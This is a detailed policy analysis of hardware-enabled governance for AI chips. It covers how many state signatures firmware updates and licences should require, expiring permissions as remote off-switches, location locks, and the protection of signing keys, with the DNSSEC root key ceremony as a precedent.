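Aarne and Petrie prefer to start by requiring unanimity among a few approvers, probably major states or blocs, whose public keys go into the guarantee processor during assembly. The great advantage is that any approver can block a rule aimed at it. If a rival proposes a cap on traffic between chips that would mostly slow one approver's older clusters, that approver can refuse to sign without having to prove that the rival is acting in bad faith.

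The drawback of requiring every approver's signature is that the approver most willing to take risks sets the level of safety. Suppose the chips start with no limit on training runs, and three approvers want caps of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 operations. The third will not sign anything stricter than 10^27, so that becomes the limit. If two signatures were enough, the other two could agree on 10^26. Aarne and Petrie point out that a larger group of approvers is likely to include one even more willing to take risks.

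This argument assumes that new rules add restrictions. If the chips leave the factory with strict limits, loosening them also requires every state's signature, so the most cautious state can block the change. Aarne and Petrie can imagine states starting this way after a major AI accident, by banning all large workloads and then exempting types that prove safe. When changes must be unanimous, the initial rules may therefore matter more than most later votes.

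Requiring unanimity also slows updates. If each of five approvers independently had a 90% chance of accepting an update, all five would accept it about 59% of the time, while at least four would do so about 92% of the time. With ten approvers, the chance of unanimity would fall to 35%. Real governments do not decide independently, so these figures only illustrate how quickly unanimity becomes harder to reach as approvers are added. The delay could be especially harmful when the update repairs a security flaw, because an approver that was secretly exploiting the flaw would have a strong incentive to withhold its signature.

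Under a supermajority rule, no single state can block a change. Such a rule could also restrain a dominant state. If changes needed the approval of four out of five states, four could limit the largest training runs even if the leading AI power objected. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept such a system if they were unsure which of them would one day be outvoted. However, a state with a clear lead would have little doubt that it would be the one outvoted, so it would have less reason to accept.

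But the same four states could also sign a rule that slows a type of chip or model used mainly by the fifth. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the motive might be a political quarrel, or a wish to make a leading AI developer share its technology. They see no clear mechanism that would guarantee neutral rules. A weak state is even more vulnerable than a strong one, because it has less to offer another state in return for also refusing to sign.

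Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto, whatever the formal voting system. Those that can make advanced chips could also credibly refuse to join and keep producing chips without flexHEGs. A guaranteed minimum of computation might make being outvoted easier to accept, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would agree to a system that could shut it out of frontier research indefinitely. Rule changes would probably require unanimity among the strongest states, with a lesser role for other states.

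That gives smaller states little reason to join. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a bloc of them act as one collective approver. The bloc could use k-of-n approval internally. If it had 20 members and needed 14 to agree before it signed, any seven could block its signature and so veto the update.

A veto that requires seven members of the bloc would work well against a rule that hurt many small states at once, such as one that disadvantaged countries without a chip industry. It would do much less for a single small state targeted by a rule, since that state would have to persuade six others to join it. A major power could also gain a second veto by winning over seven members.

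### Lower thresholds for smaller changes

The threshold can vary by update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change to the whole system might require a supermajority, while a smaller majority could alter a settings file within a specified range. For example, new code might need signatures from all five states, but three could move the cap on training runs anywhere between 10^26 and 10^27 operations. The states would have their hardest argument once, over the range, and could then react quickly to new evidence.

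The guarantee processor would have to confirm that such an update changes only the permitted settings. If the device relied on a label supplied with the update, three states could label new code as a settings change and avoid the higher threshold.

Even a genuine change of settings can be abusive if the permitted range is too wide. Three states could choose the lowest allowed limit on traffic between chips because it would hurt a fourth. Before agreeing to a range, each state should ask whether it could accept the worst value in it.

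Graded thresholds do not solve the problem of urgent repairs. A repair usually replaces code, and the new code can make the device do anything it is capable of. A lower threshold for "security fixes" would therefore give a smaller group the power to rewrite the whole system. But keeping the higher threshold leaves a dangerous flaw open for as long as one approver holds out.

### When an update changes who may sign

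An update can change the list of authorised signers and the value of *k*. This is useful if a new state joins or an approver needs to replace a stolen key, but the same power could undo every other protection in the system.

In the four-of-five system, states A, B, C and D could approve an update that removes E and lowers the threshold to three. A, B and C could then remove D and lower the threshold to two. After these two valid updates, any two of the three remaining states could control chips that originally required approval from four of the five.

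A coalition could get a similar result by adding signers. Suppose an update admits three of A's close allies but leaves the threshold at four. A and these allies can then pass any rule without the other original members, and blocking a rule takes five refusals instead of two. Rival halves of the group could also approve contradictory updates, since two groups of four need not share a member. B, C and D should refuse to sign such an update, but they might overlook a short change to the signer list in a long firmware release.

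Requiring unanimity gives better protection, because no state would knowingly sign a rule change that removed it. However, a state could sign away its veto without noticing.

Petrie and colleagues' 2024 interim report lists the effects of changing who may vote as an open research question. One precaution is to require every current signer to approve any change to the list of signers or the voting threshold. But that requirement is part of the firmware, so a supermajority that can replace the firmware can delete it. To be secure, the requirement would have to be in logic that no update can modify. Petrie and Aarne say this is also true of any specific commitment about future updates.

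A simpler option is to make the keys permanent. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this for operating licences, with chips storing a single licence provider's public key in unmodifiable memory. Five approvers could store their keys in the same way, but then they could not admit a new member or replace a stolen key for the life of the chip. They would also have no remedy if one of the approver states broke up.

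It might be enough to make a narrower rule permanent, for example that no update may remove a signer without that signer's consent or raise the number of refusals needed to block an update. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a precise rule against future rulesets that favour particular states. A rule about the signer list is much easier to write, because the device only has to compare two lists and do some arithmetic. The main drawback is that nobody could correct a mistake in the rule's logic.

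Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. States could do this in practice by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. No coalition could then impose a new restriction on an unwilling owner, but nobody could tighten the rules in response to a new danger or force an owner to fix a security flaw.

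### Votes on individual training runs

Some proposals would have states approve particular training runs as well as, or instead of, general rules. Sastry and colleagues describe digital "votes" and "vetoes" over large runs, with chips that start work only when all parties have signed the workload. They compare this to permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They call the idea speculative and think only extreme scenarios might justify it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a similar scheme among the features that states in a chip agreement could require.

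Requiring every state to sign a rule change protects each of them from new restrictions, because a single refusal keeps the old rule in place and developers carry on as before. But if every state must sign off on a training run, any one of them can stop a rival's research by refusing. A low threshold for approving runs would protect developers better. If any two of five states could authorise a run, four would have to refuse to stop it.

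The voters would also need details of the run they were voting on, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that such details may be sensitive for companies or individuals. If the voters include a developer's foreign rivals, the application could show them what the developer is building and when. Because each vote would concern an identifiable project, it would be a form of discretionary enforcement, with more opportunities for favouritism than a vote on a rule that binds everyone.

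### What happens if the signers collude

Aarne and Petrie argue that requiring the consent of several states would help prevent any one of them from using the system for its own political ends. The requirement helps against a state acting alone, but not when enough signers want the same thing or can be persuaded to sign.

Even requiring unanimity would not stop the approvers from agreeing to hold back countries outside their group. It would not protect their own citizens either. If all five approvers wanted the names of people renting large amounts of computing power, they could approve a rule requiring those names to be reported, and the people affected would have no key to block it.

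The signers do not need to share a goal. A could support B's preferred rule in exchange for B's signature on a rule aimed at E. A could also put pressure on states that depend on it for military protection or for chips. If two of the five approvers felt unable to refuse A, then under a four-of-five rule A would need to persuade only one more. Requiring unanimity would be a much stronger protection because A would also need E's signature, but A might get it by threatening sanctions. The device cannot distinguish a signature given freely from one given under pressure.

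A state without its own chip engineers might also sign because an ally had already done so. Four signatures could then reflect only one or two serious reviews of the code.

The best defence against abuse is to choose approvers whose interests conflict. Aarne and Petrie expect a larger and more diverse group to give better protection, and the United States and China do seem less likely than two close allies to conspire against each other's chip owners. But their rivalry also makes them slow to agree on a rule that both need. They might also still cooperate against third countries, if each would rather have one serious competitor than several.

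Requiring several states to approve an update protects the states that can block it. Other states get only as much protection as the blocking states choose to give them. The requirement also doesn't stop a state from causing harm by withholding its signature, which becomes a serious threat once the chips' firmware can expire.

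## Expiring permissions and the power to shut chips down

A state cannot reliably switch off someone else's chips by sending them an order to stop, because the owner can block the order by filtering network traffic or disconnecting the machine. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider a permission that expires to be the only reliable remote off-switch. If the owner blocks messages to a chip that needs regular renewals, the chip stops working when its permission expires. The owner cannot forge a renewal without the authority's private key.

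In the proposals, either a licence or a firmware release can expire, though no law requires either kind of expiry. An authority can refuse a licence to a single owner, whereas a firmware release's lifetime applies equally to every chip that runs it.

### How a permission runs out

A licence can cover a period of time or an amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* compares licences to temporary passwords that unlock a set number of operations or memory transfers. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains another licence.

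If the licence covers a period of time, the chip needs a clock that its owner cannot stop. Petrie and Aarne suggest a secure real-time clock or a counter of the chip's cycles. The counter stops while the chip is idle, so a chip that ran only half the time could stretch 90 days' worth of cycles over 180 days. An owner who expected a refusal could leave some machines idle in advance and use up their allowance afterwards. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a possible remedy, but the authority would then also learn how busy each chip is.

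A licence can also force an owner to install new firmware. In Petrie and Aarne's version, each licence specifies a minimum firmware version, and the guarantee processor stops the chip if the installed version is older. With three-month licences, an owner could put off an update for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but give operators more work. Licences can arrive by any route, so a data centre with no internet connection could still receive them, for example through a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction.

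Aarne and Petrie suggest that updates to the earliest flexHEG firmware expire after about one month, since developers are most likely to find bugs that need quick repair during that period, and that later updates expire after perhaps three months. Each update sets its own lifetime, which an onboard clock tracks, so approvers should check the lifetime as carefully as the rules. Cutting it from 90 days to seven would raise the number of renewal deadlines from about four a year to 52.

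Aarne and Petrie see problems with an alternative to forced expiry, in which states ask owners to prove which firmware release they run and threaten to retaliate against those who fall behind. If chips can return to older firmware, an owner could prove that it had updated and then switch back. If rollback protection prevents that, a state could still quietly wait until everyone else had updated, because no expiry date would limit the delay. It would then own the only chips still able to break the new rules.

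### An off-switch built into the silicon

A licence check in firmware would be the quickest to introduce. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that existing chips could support one within a year if they had firmware verification, rollback protection and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 had all three. But a firmware check might give a skilled attacker a single point to defeat.

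Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip itself. Each block controls a minor but essential function, such as some of the chip's addition or the routing of data, and works independently of the others:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authority.
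2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce, so nobody can use an old licence again.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops the function it controls.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. Ansari notes that this layout is weak in one respect, because the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect physically but is a single point of failure. Ansari says both designs still need research and development.

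The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. This stops an owner from carrying a saved allowance through a restart, but a power cut could leave a lawful owner needing new licences immediately. The nonces add up to about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, so a one-way link for incoming licences would not be enough. Petrie acknowledges that this outgoing data may worry operators of isolated data centres.

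The authority would also have to sign so many licences that only an automated system could issue them. Petrie, for example, assumes a million chips, a thousand blocks per chip and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day. Officials would probably decide whose requests the system rejects, and they might be able to disable a company's chips just by adding its name to a list.

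### What follows from a permanent issuer's key

In Petrie's main design, the manufacturer builds the authority's public key into the circuit. The blocks hold no secret for an attacker to extract, and nobody can misconfigure the key after the chip leaves the factory. This also gives the owner some protection, because no later update can make the chip require another issuer's approval.

But mistakes and losses become permanent too. If someone destroyed every copy of the private key, nobody could ever license the chips again. A thief with a copy could issue unlimited valid licences, and no update could make the chips reject them. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from one theft.

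A permanent key also makes it hard to transfer control to an international body. Suppose chips made in 2030 carry a US regulator's key, and in 2032 several states agree to license chips jointly. The regulator could hand over its private key, but it could not easily prove that it had kept no copy. With a copy, it could keep licensing chips that the other states wanted to stop. The new body would have to accept that risk or wait, possibly for years, for owners to replace the chips.

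Petrie leaves open how authorities should decide whom to license. The design aims to stop outsiders from misusing the blocks to disable lawful chips, but an issuer can unfairly refuse a licence without exploiting any flaw. The harder the off-switch is to remove, the fewer options an owner has after a refusal. Petrie also suggests that a later version could license only particular models or approved workloads, which would let the issuer control what people compute as well as whether they can compute.

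### How expiry turns a veto into a threat

If firmware expires, a state that vetoes a new rule can stop every chip, whereas with firmware that never expires, the veto only keeps the old rule in place and everyone can keep working.

Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, must all sign each new release, and the current one expires after 90 days. B and C have a replacement ready that repairs a security flaw. A says it will sign only if B shares its chipmaking technology. With a week to go, B has to choose between sharing the technology and losing the use of its AI data centres. Aarne and Petrie warn that approvers could use such deadlines to extract excessive concessions. The chips could also lock down without a threat from anyone if negotiators failed to agree in time.

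A's own flexHEG chips would stop on the same day, which makes its threat less credible. But A might rely less on AI than B does, or have a large stock of older chips without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie are most worried about an approver that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It could refuse to sign any update, and its rivals' chips would shut down while its own kept running.

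### Letting fewer signatures extend the current rules

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to separate changing the rules from keeping them. All the approvers would still have to sign a new release, but a smaller number, *m* of the *n* approvers, could extend the lifetime of the current one. The number of refusals that shuts the chips down follows from *m* just as the number that blocks an update follows from *k*:

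*n* − *m* + 1

For three blocs, the possible thresholds work out as follows:

| Signatures needed to extend (*m*) | Refusals that shut the chips down | Who can shut the chips down | Who can keep the old rules alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Only all three blocs together | Any one bloc |
| 2 | 2 | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| 3 | 1 | Any one bloc | Only all three blocs together |

The number of signatures needed to keep the old rules in force and the number of refusals needed to shut the chips down always add up to *n* + 1, which is four here. Requiring one more refusal for a shutdown therefore reduces by one the number of signatures needed to keep outdated rules in force.

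Suppose a serious accident persuades A and B that the cap on training runs is too high, but C disagrees. If an extension needs only one signature, C can veto the lower cap and renew the old one every 90 days indefinitely. A and B can limit their own developers voluntarily, but they can't use the deadline to pressure C into accepting new rules.

If an extension needs two signatures, C cannot extend the old rules alone. A and B still cannot impose the lower cap without C's signature, but they can refuse an extension and leave C to choose between the lower cap and a general shutdown. C's veto therefore protects it much less than it appears to. A and B could also apply this pressure selfishly, for example to make C give up technology. Aarne and Petrie note this danger, but add that some people might welcome such leverage if a group used it to secure safer development or a fairer distribution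 of AI's benefits.

If all three signatures are needed, any bloc can shut everything down and the extension procedure gives no protection.

Extending old rules also keeps the old firmware in use, along with any security flaws it has. A bloc exploiting a flaw could veto the repair and, with *m* = 1, keep the faulty version valid by itself. Even after signing the repair, it could secretly extend the old version for some of its own data centres. A low threshold therefore also requires a way to record what each approver signs.

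The table assumes that everyone can obtain an extension once it exists. With *m* = 2, A and B might sign one and give it only to their own data centres, so that only C's chips would stop. To make this harder, the chips could accept only extensions that apply to every device running the release. C could then use any copy that leaked, and A and B would struggle to keep the file secret after installing it on hundreds of thousands of chips.

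More approvers would raise both the number of refusals needed to shut the chips down and the number of signatures needed to keep the old rules in force. With five approvers and *m* = 3, each number would be three. But this helps only if the approvers act independently. If two of the five always follow a third, that third approver controls enough votes to do either.

For three rival blocs, the choice of *m* depends mainly on whether they fear coercion more than being stuck with outdated rules. A threshold of one seems safer at the start, when the blocs have little reason to trust each other with a shutdown and are unlikely to join under a higher threshold. But it would be a poor choice if the initial firmware had not been thoroughly tested.

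### Licences that any one state can sign

The same arithmetic applies to operating licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could accept a licence from any one of several major states. If there were five such states, a licence would need only one signature (*m* = 1), and all five would have to refuse before an owner's chips stopped. If a licence needed three signatures, three refusals would be enough. If it needed all five, any one state could stop any chip by refusing to sign.

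Requiring several signatures to issue a licence protects against theft but makes abuse easier. Petrie recommends that several independent parties be needed to use a licensing key, so that a thief who compromises one of them cannot issue licences. But each extra signature gives another party a chance to block a lawful owner, and adds another key whose loss could stop the chips.

Accepting any one state's signature protects owners well if the five states are rivals. If the United States refused to license a cloud company, the company could ask China. China might want something in return, such as access to customers' data, but the company would still have a choice. A company or small country that all five states disliked would not.

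The same rule makes the licence much less useful against real violators, because a state could keep its own chips licensed. Aarne and Petrie describe the "missing chips problem", in which a government claims to have lost chips that it has moved to a secret data centre. Refusing to license those chips would reassure other states that nobody was using them. But if one signature is enough, the government hiding the chips can license them itself, and other states would find it technically hard to confirm that it had not.

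Licences would do little to protect citizens from their own government if it were the only issuer. Aarne and Petrie give the example of chips that need a licence from the government of the country where they operate. That government could stop a newspaper or an opposition party from using its chips by refusing it a licence. A licence from a foreign state could let the newspaper or party keep using them, but few governments would want a rival to be able to overrule their decisions at home.

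### Location locks as off-switches

A location lock makes a chip stop, or enter a restricted mode, if it cannot verify that it is near an authorised landmark server. Each reply from the server works like a short-term licence that the owner cannot forge and the chip must keep renewing.

Nvidia's location check already depends on servers that Nvidia runs itself, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. If a chip needed approval from those servers to run, Nvidia could shut it down, and so could any government able to give Nvidia orders.

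An operator could abuse a location lock in several ways:

| What the landmark's operator does | Whose chips stop | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores requests from chosen devices | Selected owners' | Requests that do not identify the device |
| Answers only devices that identify themselves | Those of owners who stay anonymous | Landmarks run by other states |
| Delays its replies or turns the server off | All those that depend on that server | Landmarks run by other states, close enough to count |

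The chip uses the server's reply time to calculate its maximum possible distance from the server. If the server waits an extra five milliseconds, that distance grows by about 750 kilometres, which could be enough to make the chip fail the location test. The owner might mistake this for an ordinary network fault.

Petrie and colleagues suggest making chips' requests anonymous, so that an operator who wants to disable one company's chips does not know which requests to ignore. They acknowledge that the operator could refuse to answer any device that stays anonymous. A request's network address might also reveal which data centre it came from, unless the owner sends requests through an intermediary, which adds delay. Anonymity does not help when the operator wants to stop every chip in a country.

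They also suggest letting chips accept landmarks run by several states. A chip that needs a reply from only one of them would keep working unless they all refused, like a chip with an any-one-signature licence. But the landmarks must be close enough to the chip. Suppose a chip must prove that it is within 1,000 kilometres of a landmark, which means receiving a reply within about 6.7 milliseconds. Because signals are slower in optical fibre, only servers within about 670 kilometres by cable could reply in time. If five states run landmarks but only two have one in range, two refusals will stop the chip. A buyer should therefore count only the operators with landmarks in range of its data centre.

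Using landmarks from several states also makes the lock easier to evade. A state that wanted to help smugglers could secretly move one of its landmark servers next to their data centre, and the chips there would pass the test. To detect this, the other states would have to inspect the landmarks and compare their timings.

### The case for a mutual veto

The power to shut everything down is a danger to guard against, but Aarne and Petrie also consider the view that states should keep it. Advanced AI could affect everyone and perhaps even threaten humanity's survival, so its development should arguably continue only with the consent of all the major parties. If an extension needs every approver's signature, a state can stop the work without first proving that a risk is real.

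This view is most persuasive when delay does less harm than a mistake. Petrie gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to design biological weapons. A state that took such a finding seriously might not want to wait for its rivals to agree. If permissions did not expire, it could only veto new rules, and the dangerous work would continue under the old ones.

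But a three-month expiry would be slow to stop chips in an emergency. If the danger were discovered at a random point in the cycle, the veto would take 45 days on average to stop the chips, and could take 90. With the two licences a day in Petrie's calculation, an authority might be able to stop them within about half a day, but a cable fault or cyberattack that cut off the authority for a day could also stop them. Petrie recommends that licences last long enough, for example several days, to restore contact by other means, such as satellite links or carrying storage devices to the site.

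Users who have nothing to do with AI research would also be harmed. Suppose a hospital rents computing power to run a system that looks for strokes in brain scans. The system is years old and no state considers it dangerous. If one bloc refuses to renew the firmware because of a dispute over training runs, the hospital's system stops along with everything else running on the chips. Electricity networks and emergency call centres could face the same problem if they came to rely on AI. The more a country's public services depend on these chips, the more it would concede to keep them running. The bloc that depends on them least would have the most bargaining power, even if it had no interest in safety.

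Aarne and Petrie suggest addressing this by separating chips used for AI research from those that run finished systems, particularly critical ones. The veto would apply to the research chips. The others would run under a baseline ruleset that bars research, so they could keep working after a refusal. A hospital could then keep using AI to read scans during a dispute while large training runs stopped.

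Enforcing that separation would be difficult because research also involves running models, for example to test them or to generate training data. A rule loose enough for every hospital might also allow some research, and a strict one might stop a hospital from updating its own system. Aarne and Petrie also expect a baseline ruleset to be technically very challenging in early flexHEGs. If the first devices lack one, the veto would have to cover both hospitals and laboratories, or exempt whole sites and rely on inspectors to check that nobody was using those sites for research.

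The argument from consent supports giving every bloc a veto over new and dangerous development, but not the power to stop systems that all blocs have already accepted as safe. Until chips can reliably distinguish such development from accepted systems, states would have good reason to let a minority of approvers extend the current rules, and to rely on inspections and diplomatic pressure when an approver refuses to tighten them.

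## Protecting the signing keys and recording what is signed

A rule that four of five states must sign an update protects them only if each state controls its own key and the others can find out what that key has signed. The proposals for AI chips leave most of the details of how to ensure this for later research. The closest working precedent is the root signing key of the internet's domain name system, which its operator uses only in scripted, witnessed ceremonies.

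### How an approver can lose control of its key

A thief who copies an approver's private key can cast that approver's vote, and the approver may not notice because the original key still works. An attacker can also tamper with what the approver signs, without stealing the key. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet needed several people's signatures. They had altered the web page where the signers reviewed the transfer, so the signers approved a different transaction from the one on their screens. Extra signers gave no protection because they all relied on the same page. A state that signs the hash of a firmware file runs the same risk if an attacker controls the computer that displays the hash.

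Coercion doesn't require technical skill. A threat to an official, or a court order to the company that stores the key, can produce a valid signature.

An approver who loses a signing key can no longer vote for anything. If updates need every approver's signature, one lost key blocks every update, including the one that would replace the key. Backups reduce that danger, but each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

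An illustration with invented figures shows how the number of required signatures affects these risks. Suppose there are five signers, and an attacker has independently compromised each one's key with probability 5%. A forged update needs at least *k* compromised keys, so its probability is

P(forgery) = Σ C(5, *j*) × 0.05^*j* × 0.95^(5 − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to 5

where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* signers from five. Suppose also that each signer has a 5% chance of being unavailable when an update is due. Absences block the update if at least 5 − *k* + 1 signers are missing.

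| Signatures needed (*k*) | Chance of a forged update | Chance that absences block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The forgery figures are low mainly because of the assumption of independence, which is doubtful. Signers may buy the same security device, use the same software to review updates, or depend on the same ally. If there were a 1% chance that an attacker knew of a flaw exposing all five keys, the chance of forgery would be at least 1% at every threshold. For *k* = 5, that is more than 30,000 times the figure in the table. Buying devices from different manufacturers and reviewing updates on separate systems might therefore reduce the risk of forgery more than adding another signer. Signers' absences would also coincide, for example during a war or a long network failure.

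### Sealing a key and splitting it

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant computer that generates a private key and signs with it on request, without revealing the key. An intruder who takes over an office network might trick the module into signing something but could not easily copy the key and use it elsewhere.

Threshold cryptography divides control of a single key among several people. In the simplest version, secret sharing, any *k* of *n* shares are enough to reconstruct a secret. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

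*y* = 7 + 4*x*

and gives each person one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point fits a line through any secret. Real schemes use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing at all. To require five shares, the dealer would use a curve that takes five points to determine.

Whoever combines the shares has the whole key for a moment and could copy it. Threshold signature schemes avoid this by having each person use their share to compute part of a signature. The parts then combine into an ordinary signature without anyone assembling the key.

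For chip updates, threshold signing is better suited to protecting one state's key than to voting among states. A state could divide its key among five agencies and require three of them to sign. This would protect the key against a rogue official or a fire in one building, but the state's own government could still order the agencies to cooperate. If each state signs with its own key, the signatures show which states approved an update, whereas a threshold signature usually doesn't reveal who took part. Separate keys also work with any signature method, while threshold versions of quantum-resistant signatures are less mature.

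### How the internet's root key is used

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Its security extensions, DNSSEC, add signatures to the answers so that forged answers can be detected. These signatures form a chain that leads back to a single root key. Resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for users, store the public half of this key. The private half belongs to Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) and is an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names.

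Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of seven "crypto officers" must help activate the HSM that contains the key. They must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone. Each of PTI's two facilities has its own seven officers.

A signing takes more than three people. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets minimum numbers for each role, which add up to nine:

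| Role | Minimum present | What each person holds or does |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Runs the ceremony and holds the guard key to the officers' deposit boxes |
| Internal witness | 2 | Attests that everyone followed the script |
| Safe controller | 2 | One knows the combination of the HSM safe, the other that of the safe with the deposit boxes |
| Crypto officer | 3 | Holds the key to a deposit box containing a credential for the HSM |
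| System administrator | 1 | Repairs equipment and holds the codes for the access and alarm systems |

The controllers open the two safes. Each officer then removes a credential from a deposit box, which opens only with both the officer's key and the administrator's guard key. The officers insert their credentials into the HSM one at a time. Under the policy, every smartcard has the same published PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from the locks and the people watching.

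Before the HSM signs anything, the participants check the file that Verisign sent. A Verisign representative they know may read its hash aloud over a speakerphone, or the software may trace the file back to the previous request. This check addresses the weakness that the Bybit thieves exploited, because the hash arrives by a route that an attacker who has compromised the signing computer does not control.

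The ceremony produces enough signatures for the next quarter, each valid for 21 days, so PTI does not need the root key again until the next ceremony. After the signing, the participants seal the equipment and credentials in tamper-evident bags and return them to the safes.

Outsiders can watch IANA's key ceremonies. *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, the notice for a ceremony in November 2025, lists a few places for observers and a live broadcast. The *DNSSEC Information* page links to scripts, audit logs and photographs from past ceremonies.

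A separate group of seven people protects the backups. Each holds one share of the key that encrypts the backups, typically in a bank deposit box, and proves once a year that the share is still there. Five shares are enough to recover the key. The encrypted backups stay in PTI's safes, so five members who conspired would still have to get into a facility.

### Where the comparison with rival states fails

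Crypto officers control access to the key, but they do not have a veto. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows PTI to drill open the officers' deposit boxes, on film, if too few officers can attend before the current signatures expire and their physical keys are unavailable. If PTI can't use either facility, it may generate a temporary root key in another HSM elsewhere and publish that key for resolvers to trust.

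These emergency powers make sense for a service that everyone wants to keep running, but in a chip agreement they would let whoever owned the building override a state that had deliberately stayed away. If chips could not accept an emergency replacement key, however, a missing approver could block updates indefinitely.

Both facilities are also in the United States. The November 2025 ceremony took place in Culpeper, Virginia, and *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) shows one in El Segundo, California, in August 2026. American courts and security agencies can therefore gain physical access to every working copy of the root key, even though the officers are independent of PTI. Rivals would probably insist on keeping their own keys in their own territory.

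The witnesses' work would also be harder. Under IANA's policy, PTI may use the root key only to sign the root zone's set of keys or to prove that it possesses the root key. The set of keys is a short file that participants can check during a ceremony. They could not review new firmware for a guarantee processor in an afternoon, so each state would have to finish its review beforehand and use the ceremony to confirm the firmware's hash.

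Rival states could still use much of the procedure. One state could invite the others to watch it generate its key, record the serial numbers of the HSMs and seal the backups. Observers could return for each signing, but they could only vouch for what they saw. A state that had smuggled out a copy of the key could sign again in private.

If PTI reasonably fears that future ceremonies will be impossible, it may generate signatures further ahead than usual and store them securely until they are needed. States could likewise sign several extensions of the chips' current firmware in advance to prevent an accidental shutdown, but anyone who obtained those files could keep the old rules in force after the states had changed their minds.

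### Replacing keys and signature methods

Regularly replacing, or rotating, a key limits how long a stolen copy remains useful. DNSSEC has used a root key since 2010, but rotation has been slow. PTI first replaced the key in 2018, after a postponement in 2017. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports that PTI generated another successor in 2023 but retired it because the manufacturer was ending support for the HSMs.

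PTI generated the current key in 2024 and published it well before using it. ICANN (2026) warned that resolvers might fail to find websites after the switch if their operators had not installed the new key. The switch took place on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the switch had gone as planned, although ICANN was assessing reports of problems in some systems. PTI is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

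AI chips could change keys faster if they already had to install new firmware every three months. One release could add an approver's new public key, and the next could remove the old one. This works for planned changes, but a thief with the old key could use it while chips still accept both. After a theft, the approvers would need to issue an update immediately to remove the stolen key, and owners would need to install it before their current firmware expired.

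Changing the signature method takes longer still. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) sets out a four-year plan, from 2027 to 2030, to replace the root key's RSA signatures with another method, ECDSA. A large enough quantum computer could break both. The US standards agency NIST published its first standards for general-purpose quantum-resistant signatures in 2024, but even the smallest version of the main standard produces signatures of about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA. These would not fit in most DNS responses, which ICANN wants to keep below 1,232 bytes during the change.

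A firmware file has no such limit, and five quantum-resistant signatures would add a negligible 12 kilobytes or so. It would make sense to build the quantum-resistant check into chips from the start, because the code that verifies firmware may be permanent. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) treats a broken algorithm as a compromise of the key, as it does stolen equipment. Chips that could not change their algorithm might have no way to recover from such a break.

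### How a state could sign two conflicting updates

A signing key's owner can cheat even if the key is perfectly guarded. Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, must all sign new firmware, but any one of them can extend the current release to prevent a shutdown. Release 7 allows training runs of up to 10^27 operations and expires on 31 March. After an accident, all three sign release 8, which lowers the cap to 10^26. A then secretly signs an extension of release 7 until 30 June and installs it in one of its own data centres.

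The chips there keep running under the old cap. Aarne and Petrie, who describe this double-signing problem, point out that those chips cannot detect that release 8 exists. Everyone else has given up the larger training runs, so A gains an advantage by appearing to cooperate.

If an extension required two signatures, A would need an accomplice, but any two blocs could then threaten a shutdown. Other remedies would not change the number of signatures required.

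**Serial numbers** would help the signing device track what it had approved. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor, which would add a serial number or timestamp to every update or extension. Suppose A's device gives its approval of release 8 the number 41, and A then asks it to extend release 7 over the same period. The device could reject the request because the dates conflict, or it could sign the extension as number 42. If it signed, A's next public signature would be number 43, and the other blocs would ask to see number 42.

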